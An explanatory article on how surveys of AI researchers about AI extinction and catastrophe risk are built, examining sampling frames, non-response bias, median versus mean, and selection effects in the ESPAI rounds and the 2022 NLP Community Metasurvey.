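# Who answers surveys about AI alignment and catastrophe, and how selection affects the results

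## How a survey figure about AI catastrophe is produced

Since at least 2009, researchers have surveyed experts in artificial intelligence about when machines will match human abilities and what will happen to people afterwards. Many of these surveys ask how likely AI is to lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. Much of the worry behind that question concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes a failure of alignment as getting "exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

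Three results come up often. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among researchers who have published at leading machine-learning conferences and journals. It asks them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, meaning that humanity loses control over its future without necessarily dying out. The median answer, the middle one when all are ranked, was 5% in 2023. In 2024 it was 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, reported that 36% of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, agreed that an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war is plausible this century. In February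 2026, a group of AI safety leaders gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

These figures cannot be ranked as they stand, so they do not show that the NLP researchers are the most worried. The NLP figure of 36% is a share of people, while the others are probabilities. An NLP researcher who puts the chance at 2%, and considers that enough to call the outcome plausible, adds as much to the 36% as a colleague who puts it at 60%. One can convert probabilities into a share by counting the people at or above a threshold, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 ESPAI, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The first share is well above 36% and the second is well below it. The NLP statement contained no number, so we cannot know what thresholds its respondents used.

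### From a group of people to a percentage

Surveying researchers requires a target population, the people whose opinions the survey is meant to describe, and a sampling frame, the list, or rule for making one, used to invite respondents. The two are rarely identical. For the 2024 ESPAI, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of six venues. Michael and colleagues instead defined their target population by a publication rule, which 6,323 people met. They advertised the survey openly and afterwards kept the answers of those who reported meeting the rule.

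Coverage error arises when the sampling frame leaves out part of the target population or includes people outside it. The 2024 ESPAI drew 2,052 replies, but only 1,580 remained after the authors removed people they had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that the authors also think researchers at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. This gap is a coverage error if the target population is "AI researchers", as a headline would normally put it, but not if it is people who publish at those venues.

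Most invited people do not take the survey at all. Survey researchers call this unit non-response, and it happened with roughly nine in ten of the addresses in 2024. Item non-response, when a respondent skips a question or leaves before reaching it, is less common and easier to see. For example, someone might answer ESPAI's questions on timing and close the page before the one on extinction. In 2022, 73% of ESPAI respondents finished the survey, and in 2023, 95% did.

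A low answer count on one question is weak evidence that respondents skipped it. AI Impacts shows most of its questions to a random subset of respondents so that it can ask more questions without making the survey longer. In 2023 each respondent received one of three versions of the extinction question, so the most common version has 1,321 answers out of 2,778 respondents. Critics have taken such numbers as a sign that people refused to answer, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods puts the average answer rate at 96% of those who saw a given question. Because the versions were assigned at random, the group that saw each one should resemble the full sample.

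Non-response of either kind skews a survey's results only when those who answer hold different views from those who do not. This error is called non-response bias. If people ignore an invitation because they are on holiday, there are fewer answers, but the results are not skewed. If researchers who regard AI extinction as science fiction deleted ESPAI's email more often than their worried colleagues did, the published probability would be too high, and no one could tell from the answers alone.

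Self-selection is a wider term, meaning that people decide for themselves whether to enter a survey, an event or a field, for reasons linked to their opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before it began was in the 40–60% band, against 5% among the machine-learning authors surveyed in 2023. The paper names self-selection as one likely cause of the gap, alongside changes to the question and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. Self-selection does not always favour the worried. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for predicting when AI will reach general human ability, raises the possibility that expert surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.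 This is plausible, since people who expect a technology to fail are unlikely to build a career on it.

Respondents still have to decide what the question means, and "catastrophe" can cover very different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk, gives more than 1 million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in financial loss as examples of a catastrophic outcome. By that standard, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years. A reader who took "catastrophic" to mean extinction would badly misunderstand their opinions.

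Wordings that look almost equivalent can produce very different answers. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap. Wording probably also affects answers about extinction, which is a vaguer subject than employment.

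The last step is to reduce the answers to a single summary statistic. For questions about timing, each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's three pairs, then combine the curves into one. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. For agree-or-disagree questions, analysts must still decide whom to count. Michael and colleagues computed their percentages only from people who took a side, which excluded anyone who called a question ill-posed, felt too poorly informed or preferred not to say. Such answers made up less than 20% of responses to every question. If they had reached 20%, 36% of those who took a side would be about 29% of everyone who responded.

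### Median and mean

When a survey question asks for a probability, the analyst can report either the median or the mean of the answers, and the choice can change the headline figure by a factor of three. Suppose five researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, or 21.6%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the last researcher lowered their estimate from 90% to 30%, the mean would drop to 9.6%, while the median would stay at 5%.

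In real surveys of machine-learning authors, the mean is also well above the median. On the most common version of ESPAI's extinction question, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2% in 2023, and they were 10% and 18.3% in 2024. The gap arises mostly because probabilities stop at zero. When the median is 5%, an answer can be at most 5 points below it but up to 95 points above it, so a minority with very high estimates pulls the mean up and a minority with very low estimates can't offset them.

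The 2024 answers allow a rough calculation of how much that minority contributes to the mean. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less, and three quarters gave 25% or less, while answers in the remaining quarter ran as high as 100%. Even if everyone in the lower three quarters had answered at the top of their range, they would have contributed a quarter of 1, plus a quarter of 10, plus a quarter of 25, or 9 points of a mean of about 18. The most worried quarter of respondents therefore accounts for at least half of the mean.

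If the mean exceeds the median because answers can't go below zero, the gap should shrink in proportion as the median rises, and it does. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, a much smaller gap in proportion. At the Harvard event, the median fell in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%.

Neither the median nor the mean is the correct statistic. The median describes a respondent in the middle and ignores how extreme the others are. The mean gives full weight to every estimate, including those of people who may have typed 90% without much thought. Because people like round numbers, the median can also change a lot when the answers have changed little. In 2023, 47% of those who received the most common version of the extinction question gave at least 10%, yet the median was 5%, which implies that hardly anyone gave a number between 5% and 10%.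 In 2024, the share at 10% or above, across all three versions, was 51%, and because that was more than half, the median jumped to 10%. A headline saying that researchers' estimate of the risk had doubled would be accurate about the median but quite misleading, because their mean answer rose by about two percentage points.

### Random error and bias

The NLP result is based on 327 respondents and the 2023 ESPAI on 2,778. The larger survey deserves more trust in one respect, because random error shrinks as the number of answers grows. Random error comes from chance in which people end up among the respondents. For a share *p* based on *n* answers, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a share of 36% and 327 answers, the margin is about five percentage points either way. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

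The formula assumes that respondents are a random draw from the target population, but non-response undermines this assumption. In a hypothetical field, 20% of researchers are concerned about catastrophe. A survey team invites 10,000 of them, and 20% of the concerned researchers reply, compared with 10% of the others. The team receives 400 replies from concerned researchers and 800 from the rest, so it reports that a third of the field is concerned, with a margin of error of about three points. If the team instead invites 100,000 people from a larger field with the same level of concern and the same reply rates, it receives 12,000 replies. A third still come from concerned researchers, and the margin of error falls below one point. The true share is still 20%, so the extra replies narrow the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to the true share.

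A narrow confidence interval around a published figure is easy to misread. ESPAI grew from 738 respondents in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023, and the interval around its forecast for human-level AI became visibly narrower. Grace and colleagues warn that it narrowed because the sample was larger, not because respondents' predictions had converged. The interval also doesn't account for the people who never replied.

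AI Impacts relies on this distinction when it compares ESPAI with a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues. That survey was 53% larger than the 2023 ESPAI, but only 4% of the people invited took part, compared with 15% for ESPAI. AI Impacts is defending its own work, and a higher response rate does not guarantee a smaller bias. A survey with a 4% response rate can be accurate if the people who respond hold similar views to those who don't. But a lower response rate leaves more room for error, and even at 15%, the opinions of 85% of the invited researchers are unknown.

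## Surveys of machine-learning authors

ESPAI defines an AI researcher as someone who published at one of a few leading venues in the year before the survey. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts and has run all four rounds, prefers this rule to a hand-picked list of experts because it is more transparent. A doctoral student who was the eighth author of a single conference paper in 2022 qualified for the 2023 round on the same terms as the head of a laboratory. The rule also excluded famous researchers who published nothing at those venues that year. The mix of junior and senior people probably matters little for the results on catastrophe, since Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were.

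### How AI Impacts builds its list

For the 2023 round, the team collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at six venues: the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team then searched for each person's email address in those papers, in other AI publications and elsewhere, and found 20,066. Of these, 1,607 bounced or failed, which left 18,459 working addresses.

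About 15% of the authors on the original list therefore never had a chance to take part. People who recently changed jobs are probably harder to reach, but there is no obvious reason why their opinions about extinction would be very different.

The 2022 list was much shorter. It covered only NeurIPS and ICML, and AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the people who had published there in 2021 because another survey team was using the other half. Since the split was random, it made the sample smaller without making it less representative.

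In 2024, AI Impacts again surveyed researchers from the six venues. It had 1,580 replies after removing people invited by mistake, and published its account of the round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. AI Impacts describes the round there as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because its 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

The removals also make the 2024 response rate harder to interpret. Dividing 1,580 by all 19,874 invitations gives 8%, which is too low because some of the mistaken invitations must have gone to people who never replied. If mistakes were as common among those people as among those who did reply, about 15,300 invitations went to the right people, 10% of whom answered, the same rate as before the removals. The 2023 rate was 15% excluding addresses that bounced and 14% including them, so the response rate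 fell in 2024 either way.

### Results of the four rounds

The table lists the four rounds. The number of invitations for 2022 is estimated from the 738 replies and the 17% response rate.

| Round | Venues | Replies | Response rate | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | 5% for an extremely bad long-run outcome |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML (random half of authors) | 738 | 17% of about 4,300 | 5% for an extremely bad long-run outcome; 5% or 10% for extinction or disempowerment, depending on the version |
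| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | 15% of 18,459 | 5% for an extremely bad long-run outcome; 5% for extinction or disempowerment (most common version) |
| 2024 | Same six as 2023 | 2,052, of which 1,580 kept | 10% of 19,874 | 10% for extinction or disempowerment (most common version) |

The 5% median from 2016 and the 10% median from 2024 come from different questions, so they don't show that researchers' estimate doubled. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. These range from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction given as the example of an extremely bad one. The 5% comes from this question. The 10% comes from a question, asked since 2022, that is directly about extinction or disempowerment.

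Most respondents are not pessimists about long-run outcomes. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median probabilities in 2016 were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for one that was good on balance, 20% for a neutral one, 10% for one that was bad on balance and 5% for an extremely bad one. (Each is a separate median, so they need not add up to 100%.) In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Neither that figure nor the 5% median is enough to describe respondents' views, since 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to an extremely good one.

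Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents to the long-run question who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The mean probability fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. The drop in the share is too large to put down to chance, but it may be partly due to differences in who reached the question. In 2022, 559 of the 738 respondents answered it, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023.

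Support for safety research has moved in the other direction. In 2016, 49% of those asked thought society should prioritize it more than it did at the time. The share was 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Respondents could want more safety research without thinking extinction likely, and many in 2023 were concerned about other harms. When Grace and colleagues presented eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The share was 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and 71% for worsening economic inequality.

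Expected dates have moved earlier, mostly since 2022. In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 round, 2047 in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, 2042 in 2024. The corresponding date for the automation of every occupation went from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

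Researchers who expect powerful AI sooner do not necessarily want to slow it down. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress, 39% faster progress, and 27% the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. These results do not establish a sharp change of mind since 2023, because favouring a slowdown differs from saying which speed would make one most optimistic. Showing a trend would also require respondents from the same kind of list.

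### From two venues to six

In 2023 the survey expanded beyond authors at NeurIPS and ICML to include authors at ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR, which could have made its results less comparable with earlier rounds. If the added authors held different views, including them would have changed the results even if nobody had changed their mind.

Grace and colleagues checked whether the new venues in the 2023 survey affected its results by comparing respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the sample, with everyone else. The two groups had very similar opinions. For example, their forecasts of when machines could do every job differed by about six years. That is a small difference for an event that respondents placed 93 years away, and compared with the 48 years by which the forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. The new venues therefore do not explain why forecasts moved so much closer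 in 2023.

This result is not very surprising, because the six venues publish similar work and many people publish at more than one of them. The check is good evidence that AI Impacts could drop or add one of these venues without changing its results much, but it isn't evidence about venues of a different kind.

An earlier survey suggests that the choice of conferences can matter a good deal. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people attending three conferences in 2018: ICML and IJCAI, which are among ESPAI's six venues, and HLAI, a conference on human-level AI. Across all respondents, the median forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of current human tasks within 25 years. But the conference people attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast, and those at HLAI expected the milestones sooner and with less uncertainty.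 This is unsurprising, since people who think human-level AI is centuries away have little reason to attend a conference about it. An advantage of ESPAI's venues is that they do not select for an interest in human-level AI in this way.

### Why the median rose in 2024

Between October 2023 and December 2024, the median answer to the most common version of the extinction question rose from 5% to 10%. AI Impacts used almost identical questions and the same six venues both times, so the rise must come from chance, a change in researchers' opinions, or a change in which researchers answered.

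The share of respondents who gave at least 10% is a better measure of the change than the median, which jumps between round numbers. In 2023 this share was 47%, 51% or 41%, depending on the version of the question, and about 46.5% across all three. In 2024 the combined share was 51%. If AI Impacts divided respondents among the versions in similar proportions both times, the rise was about 4.5 percentage points. With 2,637 answers in 2023 and 1,489 in 2024, the margin of error on the difference is about three points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

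A change in who answered could easily account for the whole rise. Suppose that opinions in the field did not change, that 46.5% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and that in 2023 these researchers were as likely to reply as their colleagues. In 2024, the overall response rate fell from 15% to 10%. If it fell to 11% among the more concerned researchers and to 9.2% among the others, a gap of less than two percentage points, the share of respondents giving at least 10% would have risen to 51%. No one knows whether response rates differed in this way.

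The list of people invited also changed. The 2023 round went to people who had published in 2022, and the 2024 round to people who had published in 2023. Many people would have been on both lists, but each year adds newcomers and drops people who published elsewhere or not at all. This matters if the groups that grew hold different views from the groups that shrank. According to AI Impacts, for example, 2023 respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI earlier than others did and gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. If they made up a larger share of the sample in 2024, the forecast dates would have moved earlier and the median risk would have risen, and both happened.

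AI Impacts could test this part of the explanation by reweighting the 2024 answers so that regions, and other groups whose views differ, count for as much as they did in 2023. If the rise remained, a change in the mix of those groups could not be the cause. Reweighting can't correct for a difference in concern between respondents and nonrespondents, because nonrespondents' concern is unknown. Asking the 2023 respondents the same question again, to see whether their own answers had gone up, would be a better test for that.

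The best evidence that opinion really changed is that the timing forecasts also moved. Researchers impressed by the progress of 2024 might reasonably conclude that human-level AI was both closer and more dangerous. This evidence is limited, however, because the same respondents gave both sets of answers, so an unusual sample could have shifted both. The two have also not always moved together. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell.

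Median estimates can differ considerably between surveys that recruit from the same venues. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that drew its respondents from the same two conferences as ESPAI's 2016 and 2022 rounds. The team invited 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part, a response rate of 20%. Two members of the team, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had also worked on the 2016 survey. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in both ESPAI rounds.

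The 2016 and 2019 surveys produced similar results on almost everything else. The 2019 medians for the other four outcomes, from extremely good to bad on balance, were 20%, 27%, 16% and 10%, all within four percentage points of the 2016 figures. The forecasts for human-level AI differed by one year (2060 and 2061), and Zhang and colleagues found that the researchers they contacted for the first time had expectations about progress similar to those of the 2016 respondents.

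Here too, a few different answers may have moved the median from one round number to another, so the change is not good evidence that researchers became much less worried between 2016 and 2019 and then more worried again by 2022. Zhang and colleagues had a higher response rate than the later ESPAI rounds, but that is not enough to show that 2% is the true figure. The 2016 ESPAI also had a higher response rate than the 2023 one, and both had a median of 5%.

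The 2024 result is therefore best understood as a modest rise in reported concern, with an uncertain cause. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, so a headline from September 2026 about what researchers "now" think describes their opinions at the end of 2024.

### People an author list leaves out

Even if every invited author replied, ESPAI would describe only people who publish at its venues. It would miss engineers who build and run AI systems without writing papers, researchers whose employers keep their work private, and anyone who published that year only at specialist conferences, such as those on computer vision or natural language processing. The invitation list also includes some people whom few would call AI researchers, such as a doctor credited as an author on a machine-learning paper for supplying its medical images.

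The most important gap is at the frontier companies. Their staff know more than most academics about the newest systems and work under the safety measures meant to control them. As these companies publish less, fewer of their employees will appear in a list of authors each year, even if the companies are hiring. ESPAI's coverage of them therefore probably got worse between 2016 and 2024, although AI Impacts used the same kind of sampling rule throughout. Non-response widens the gap. In 2023, the share of people working in industry was 61% as high among the respondents Grace and colleagues checked as among the non-respondents.

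This could skew the results in either direction. Frontier staff might be more worried than other researchers because they see what the systems can do, or less worried because people who fear the technology avoid working there. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 the median risk estimate was at least 5% among both industry and academic respondents. This is mildly reassuring, but "industry" includes employers ranging from frontier laboratories to firms that use machine learning to predict demand for spare parts, so the industry median reveals little about frontier staff.

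How much the gap matters depends on whose views one wants to know. Suppose that frontier staff make up 5% of all AI researchers, that none of them are on ESPAI's list, and that 80% of them would put the risk at 10% or more. Adding them would raise the 2024 share from 51% to about 52.5%, a difference one can more or less ignore when estimating what AI researchers in general think. But ESPAI couldn't be used to estimate what the people building the most capable systems think, because it would have no answers from them.

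*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities. Participants had to be AI researchers at a frontier laboratory or to have published at a top venue on AI systems that improve themselves. The research team also tried to include a variety of viewpoints. This is a sensible way to learn why researchers disagree, but it can't show how common each opinion is. Even a random sample of 25 people would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on a share of 50%, and a team that looks for variety will tend to find more of it than a random draw would.

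Another option is to invite a longer list of researchers, as O'Donovan and colleagues seem to have done for their 2025 survey. AI Impacts gives their survey about 4,250 respondents and a 4% response rate, so they must have invited roughly 100,000 researchers, five times as many as AI Impacts did. A list that long may well include many people who never publish at ESPAI's six venues.

AI Impacts objects that O'Donovan and colleagues selected the population themselves and did not make the selection transparent. It also says they appear to have excluded 20% of the completed surveys and do not seem to have reported any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. These are a competitor's criticisms, and the exclusions might have been justified, just as AI Impacts had good reason to remove 23% of its own replies in 2024. The objection about the population is the most serious. Anyone can look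 up who published at NeurIPS in 2022 and see whom ESPAI's list includes and misses. If outsiders can't check O'Donovan and colleagues' list the same way, they can't tell whether a difference between the two surveys comes from the wider range of people invited or from the 96% who did not take part.

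## The 2022 survey of NLP researchers

In May and June 2022, Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, the source of the 36% figure. They mainly wanted to learn where NLP researchers stood on debates in their field, such as whether language models understand language and whether companies have too much influence, and whether researchers judged each other's opinions accurately. Of the 32 statements that respondents could agree or disagree with, four were about major risks and artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with abilities as broad as a person's), and one of those four was about catastrophe.

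The team took the idea from the PhilPapers surveys, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers what they believed and what they thought their colleagues believed. Bourget and Chalmers suspected that the "received wisdom" of a field is often only what most people in it think their colleagues believe. Michael and colleagues argue that mistakes about colleagues' views do harm in NLP too. A junior researcher might avoid a topic she considers important because she expects reviewers to dismiss it, even though many of them agree with her.

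The survey's breadth probably made it less attractive to people with strong views on AI risk in particular. The consent form described a 20-minute questionnaire on controversial issues in NLP, so someone worried about catastrophe had no more obvious reason to take part than someone unhappy with the rules on anonymous peer review. People at the Harvard event, by contrast, had chosen to attend an evening about existential risk.

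### An open call for participants

The survey targeted everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional body. This rule is stricter than ESPAI's, which requires one paper in one year, so it left out many newcomers and occasional authors. The rule also gave respondents a definite group to make predictions about.

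Michael and colleagues advertised their survey, whereas ESPAI's team collected addresses and wrote to each person. They emailed the ACL's membership list, posted on Twitter and in Slack channels, and handed out flyers and stickers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin. To bring in more senior people, they sent personal invitations to 568 authors with at least eight qualifying papers since 2019. They promised each of the first 1,000 people to finish a $10 donation to a charity of their choice. LINGUIST List's *Call for Participation in the NLP Community Metasurvey* (2022) encouraged readers to pass the survey on to other email lists and groups.

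Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 reported enough publications to belong to the target population, and the published results cover only those 327. The team calculated from the ACL's online archive of papers that 6,323 people met the publication requirement, so about 5% of the target population took part.

This 5% is a participation share, not a response rate. A response rate is the share of invited people who reply, and nobody knows how many of the 6,323 saw an advertisement. If 1,000 did, about a third of them took part, and if 5,000 did, less than 7%. The gap between this 5% and ESPAI's 15% therefore doesn't show that NLP researchers were three times as reluctant to answer. The closest equivalent for the 2023 ESPAI is 13%, or 2,778 respondents out of about 21,800 names on the original list.

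An open call also makes it harder to study the people who didn't take part. AI Impacts knew whom it had invited, so it could look up some of the non-respondents and compare them with the people who replied. The NLP team couldn't do this, because it couldn't tell researchers who saw the advertisement and ignored it from those who never saw it.

Social networks had a good deal of influence on who saw the survey. When asked how they had heard of it, 37% of respondents named Twitter, 21% the ACL email, 19% another mailing list or messaging group, and 15% word of mouth. Around three quarters used Twitter to follow NLP research, and Michael and colleagues think this is probably one of the largest sources of bias in their sample. They argue that the results are still useful because much of the field's public debate takes place on Twitter. That is a reasonable defence for a study of how researchers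 perceive their field's debates, but it is less helpful for estimating what share of all NLP researchers consider an AI catastrophe plausible.

### How respondents compare with the field

No one has a demographic breakdown of the 6,323 people in the target population. Michael and colleagues compared their respondents with the ACL's published statistics instead, which is a rough check because many ACL members have not published two recent papers.

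The largest discrepancy is geographic. US residents made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members in 2021, while the Asia-Pacific region had 8% of respondents and 26% of members. China had 3% of respondents and 9% of members, and India had 1% and 5%. The team noticed the shortage of Asian respondents while the survey was still open, so they posted on the Chinese platform WeChat and emailed prolific authors in Asia, but received few additional replies.

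Respondents also seem fairly senior. Of the 327, 41% were faculty or senior managers, and 39% had more than 20 publications related to NLP. Students made up 35%, compared with 53% of ACL members. This difference is hard to interpret, because a first-year student can join the ACL but is unlikely to have two papers at its main venues. The share of students in the target population may well be closer to 35% than to 53%.

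Of the respondents, 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry. The team had no figures for the target population to compare these with, but suspected that academics were over-represented. Men made up 67% of respondents and women 25%, roughly in line with attendance at the ACL's 2017 conference in Vancouver.

Michael and colleagues published the raw percentages rather than reweighting the answers to correct these imbalances. They lacked true figures for the target population, so they would have had to weight towards ACL members, a different group. Some groups were also tiny. Only about three respondents were in India, and each would have had to count as five. The few researchers in Asia who answered may also have been unlike their colleagues, because the survey was in English and promoted largely on Twitter. If so, reweighting would have given their unusual answers more influence.

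These are good reasons, but the paper's correlations still put a rough limit on how much the surplus of Americans could matter. The paper lists the ten strongest correlations between a demographic trait and an answer. The weakest is 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Living in the United States is not on that list for the catastrophe statement, so its correlation with agreement can't have been much above 0.19 in either direction. A correlation of that size corresponds to a gap of roughly 19 percentage points between US respondents and the others. Counting Americans as 35% of the sample instead of 58% would then change the 36% agreement figure by about 0.23 × 19, or a little over four points.

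This imbalance could shift the result by about four points at most, and the real effect could be near zero. But the calculation assumes that the respondents outside the United States represent all researchers there, and only about a fifth of those respondents lived in the Asia-Pacific region. If researchers in China have quite different views from researchers in Europe, the error could be larger.

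### The answer scale and the 36%

The catastrophe statement was that AI or machine-learning decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as severe as all-out nuclear war. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. Michael and colleagues left out a neutral option because they wanted people to work out which side they were on, and anyone with even a slight leaning was supposed to choose one of the weak answers. People who could not take a side could choose one of the three non-committal answers, which the team left out of its percentages.

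The 36% is therefore the share of people who answered "agree" or "weakly agree" among those who chose any of the four positions on the scale. Fewer than 20% of respondents declined to choose a position on any given statement, so the 36% represents about 95 to 118 people.

Including weak agreement can make a large difference. For example, 30% of respondents agreed that funding and jobs in NLP would fall by at least half within ten years, but only 7% agreed fully, while the rest leaned towards agreeing. The paper warns that its percentages include many people who do not hold the stated opinion strongly, and this also applies to the catastrophe item.

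More than three quarters of the respondents who agreed that an AI catastrophe was plausible also expected NLP research to have a positive impact in future. Respondents who expected a positive impact were less likely to agree (32%, compared with 60% of the others), but they made up 87% of the sample. Michael and colleagues suggest that many respondents may have thought a catastrophe plausible without thinking it likely, or may have expected benefits large enough to outweigh the risk.

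### Women and under-represented minorities

Among women, 46% considered a catastrophe plausible, a higher share than among all respondents. Among people who described themselves as members of an under-represented minority in NLP, 53% did. The survey did not ask for reasons, but the authors speculate that these groups are more pessimistic about managing dangerous technology because existing systems have harmed them disproportionately. Each group had only about 80 to 85 members, so both figures have a margin of error of about 11 points, not counting any bias.

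The published 36% is too high if a group that agrees more often is over-represented among respondents, and too low if that group is under-represented. The size of the error depends on how much the group differs from everyone else. Women made up 25% of the sample and 46% of them agreed, so about 33% of the other respondents must have agreed to give a total of 36%. If women are 35% of the target population, the corrected figure is 0.35 × 46 + 0.65 × 33, or a little over 37%. If they are 15%, it is about 35%. Gender balance therefore has very little effect on the result, even if the 2017 conference is a poor guide to the field.

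The minority share matters somewhat more. This group made up 26% of respondents, and the figures imply that about 30% of everyone else agreed. The corrected figure would be about 34% if the group's true share of the target population is 16%, and about 38% if it is 36%. The direction of any error is unknown because the ACL statistics give no benchmark for this group and respondents classified themselves. Even if the group's true share were zero, the corrected figure would not fall below about 30%.

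As with ESPAI, adjusting for the mix of groups can't correct for a difference in concern between participants and non-participants. If the advertisement mostly reached people who follow debates about AI on Twitter, and those people are more worried than their colleagues, the figures for men, women and minorities could all be too high.

### Predicting colleagues' answers

After each block of statements, respondents predicted what percentage of the target population would agree with each statement, not counting people who declined to take a side. They chose one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of the chosen bands. The table compares these averages with the actual results for the four statements on AGI and major risks and for one statement about scaling, which means improving AI systems by giving them more data and computing power.

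| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century | 36% | 37% |
| AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
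| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

On the two AGI items, the average predictions were almost exactly right, although the team had deliberately left the term undefined and told people to use whatever definition they preferred. The team concludes that researchers know AGI is controversial among their colleagues. This is probably true, but the accurate averages are weaker evidence for it than they seem. People with no idea what their colleagues think will tend to choose the middle band, so their average prediction will be close to 50%, which is also close to the actual split in opinion.

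The average prediction for the catastrophe item, 37%, is further from 50%, so respondents probably had some sense that this was a minority view. Individual respondents were much less accurate than the averages. Across all statements, the average error ranged from 18.5 percentage points among people who called themselves slightly confident in their predictions to 20.9 points among those who called themselves completely confident.

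The close match between the predicted and surveyed levels of agreement on catastrophe doesn't show that the sample was representative, because the same unrepresentative group gave its own opinions and predicted those of the whole target population. Suppose that only 25% of NLP researchers consider a catastrophe plausible, and that the survey mostly reached people in circles where the idea is more popular. Those people would agree more often than their colleagues, and they would also tend to overestimate how many colleagues agree, because they judge from the people they talk to. Both figures could then be near 36% even though the true share was 25%.

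A large mismatch between predicted and actual opinion is also ambiguous. Respondents expected 47% to believe that scaling would be enough, but only 17% did. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that the field misjudges itself. But respondents may have had a roughly accurate picture of the field, and supporters of scaling, many of whom work in industry, may have been less likely to take the survey. Michael and colleagues were able to check this kind of explanation for a different statement, that NLP should draw more on other disciplines. Overall, 82% agreed, against a prediction of 53%. Among respondents in industry, 68% agreed, still well above the prediction, so a shortage of industry researchers does not fully explain that gap.

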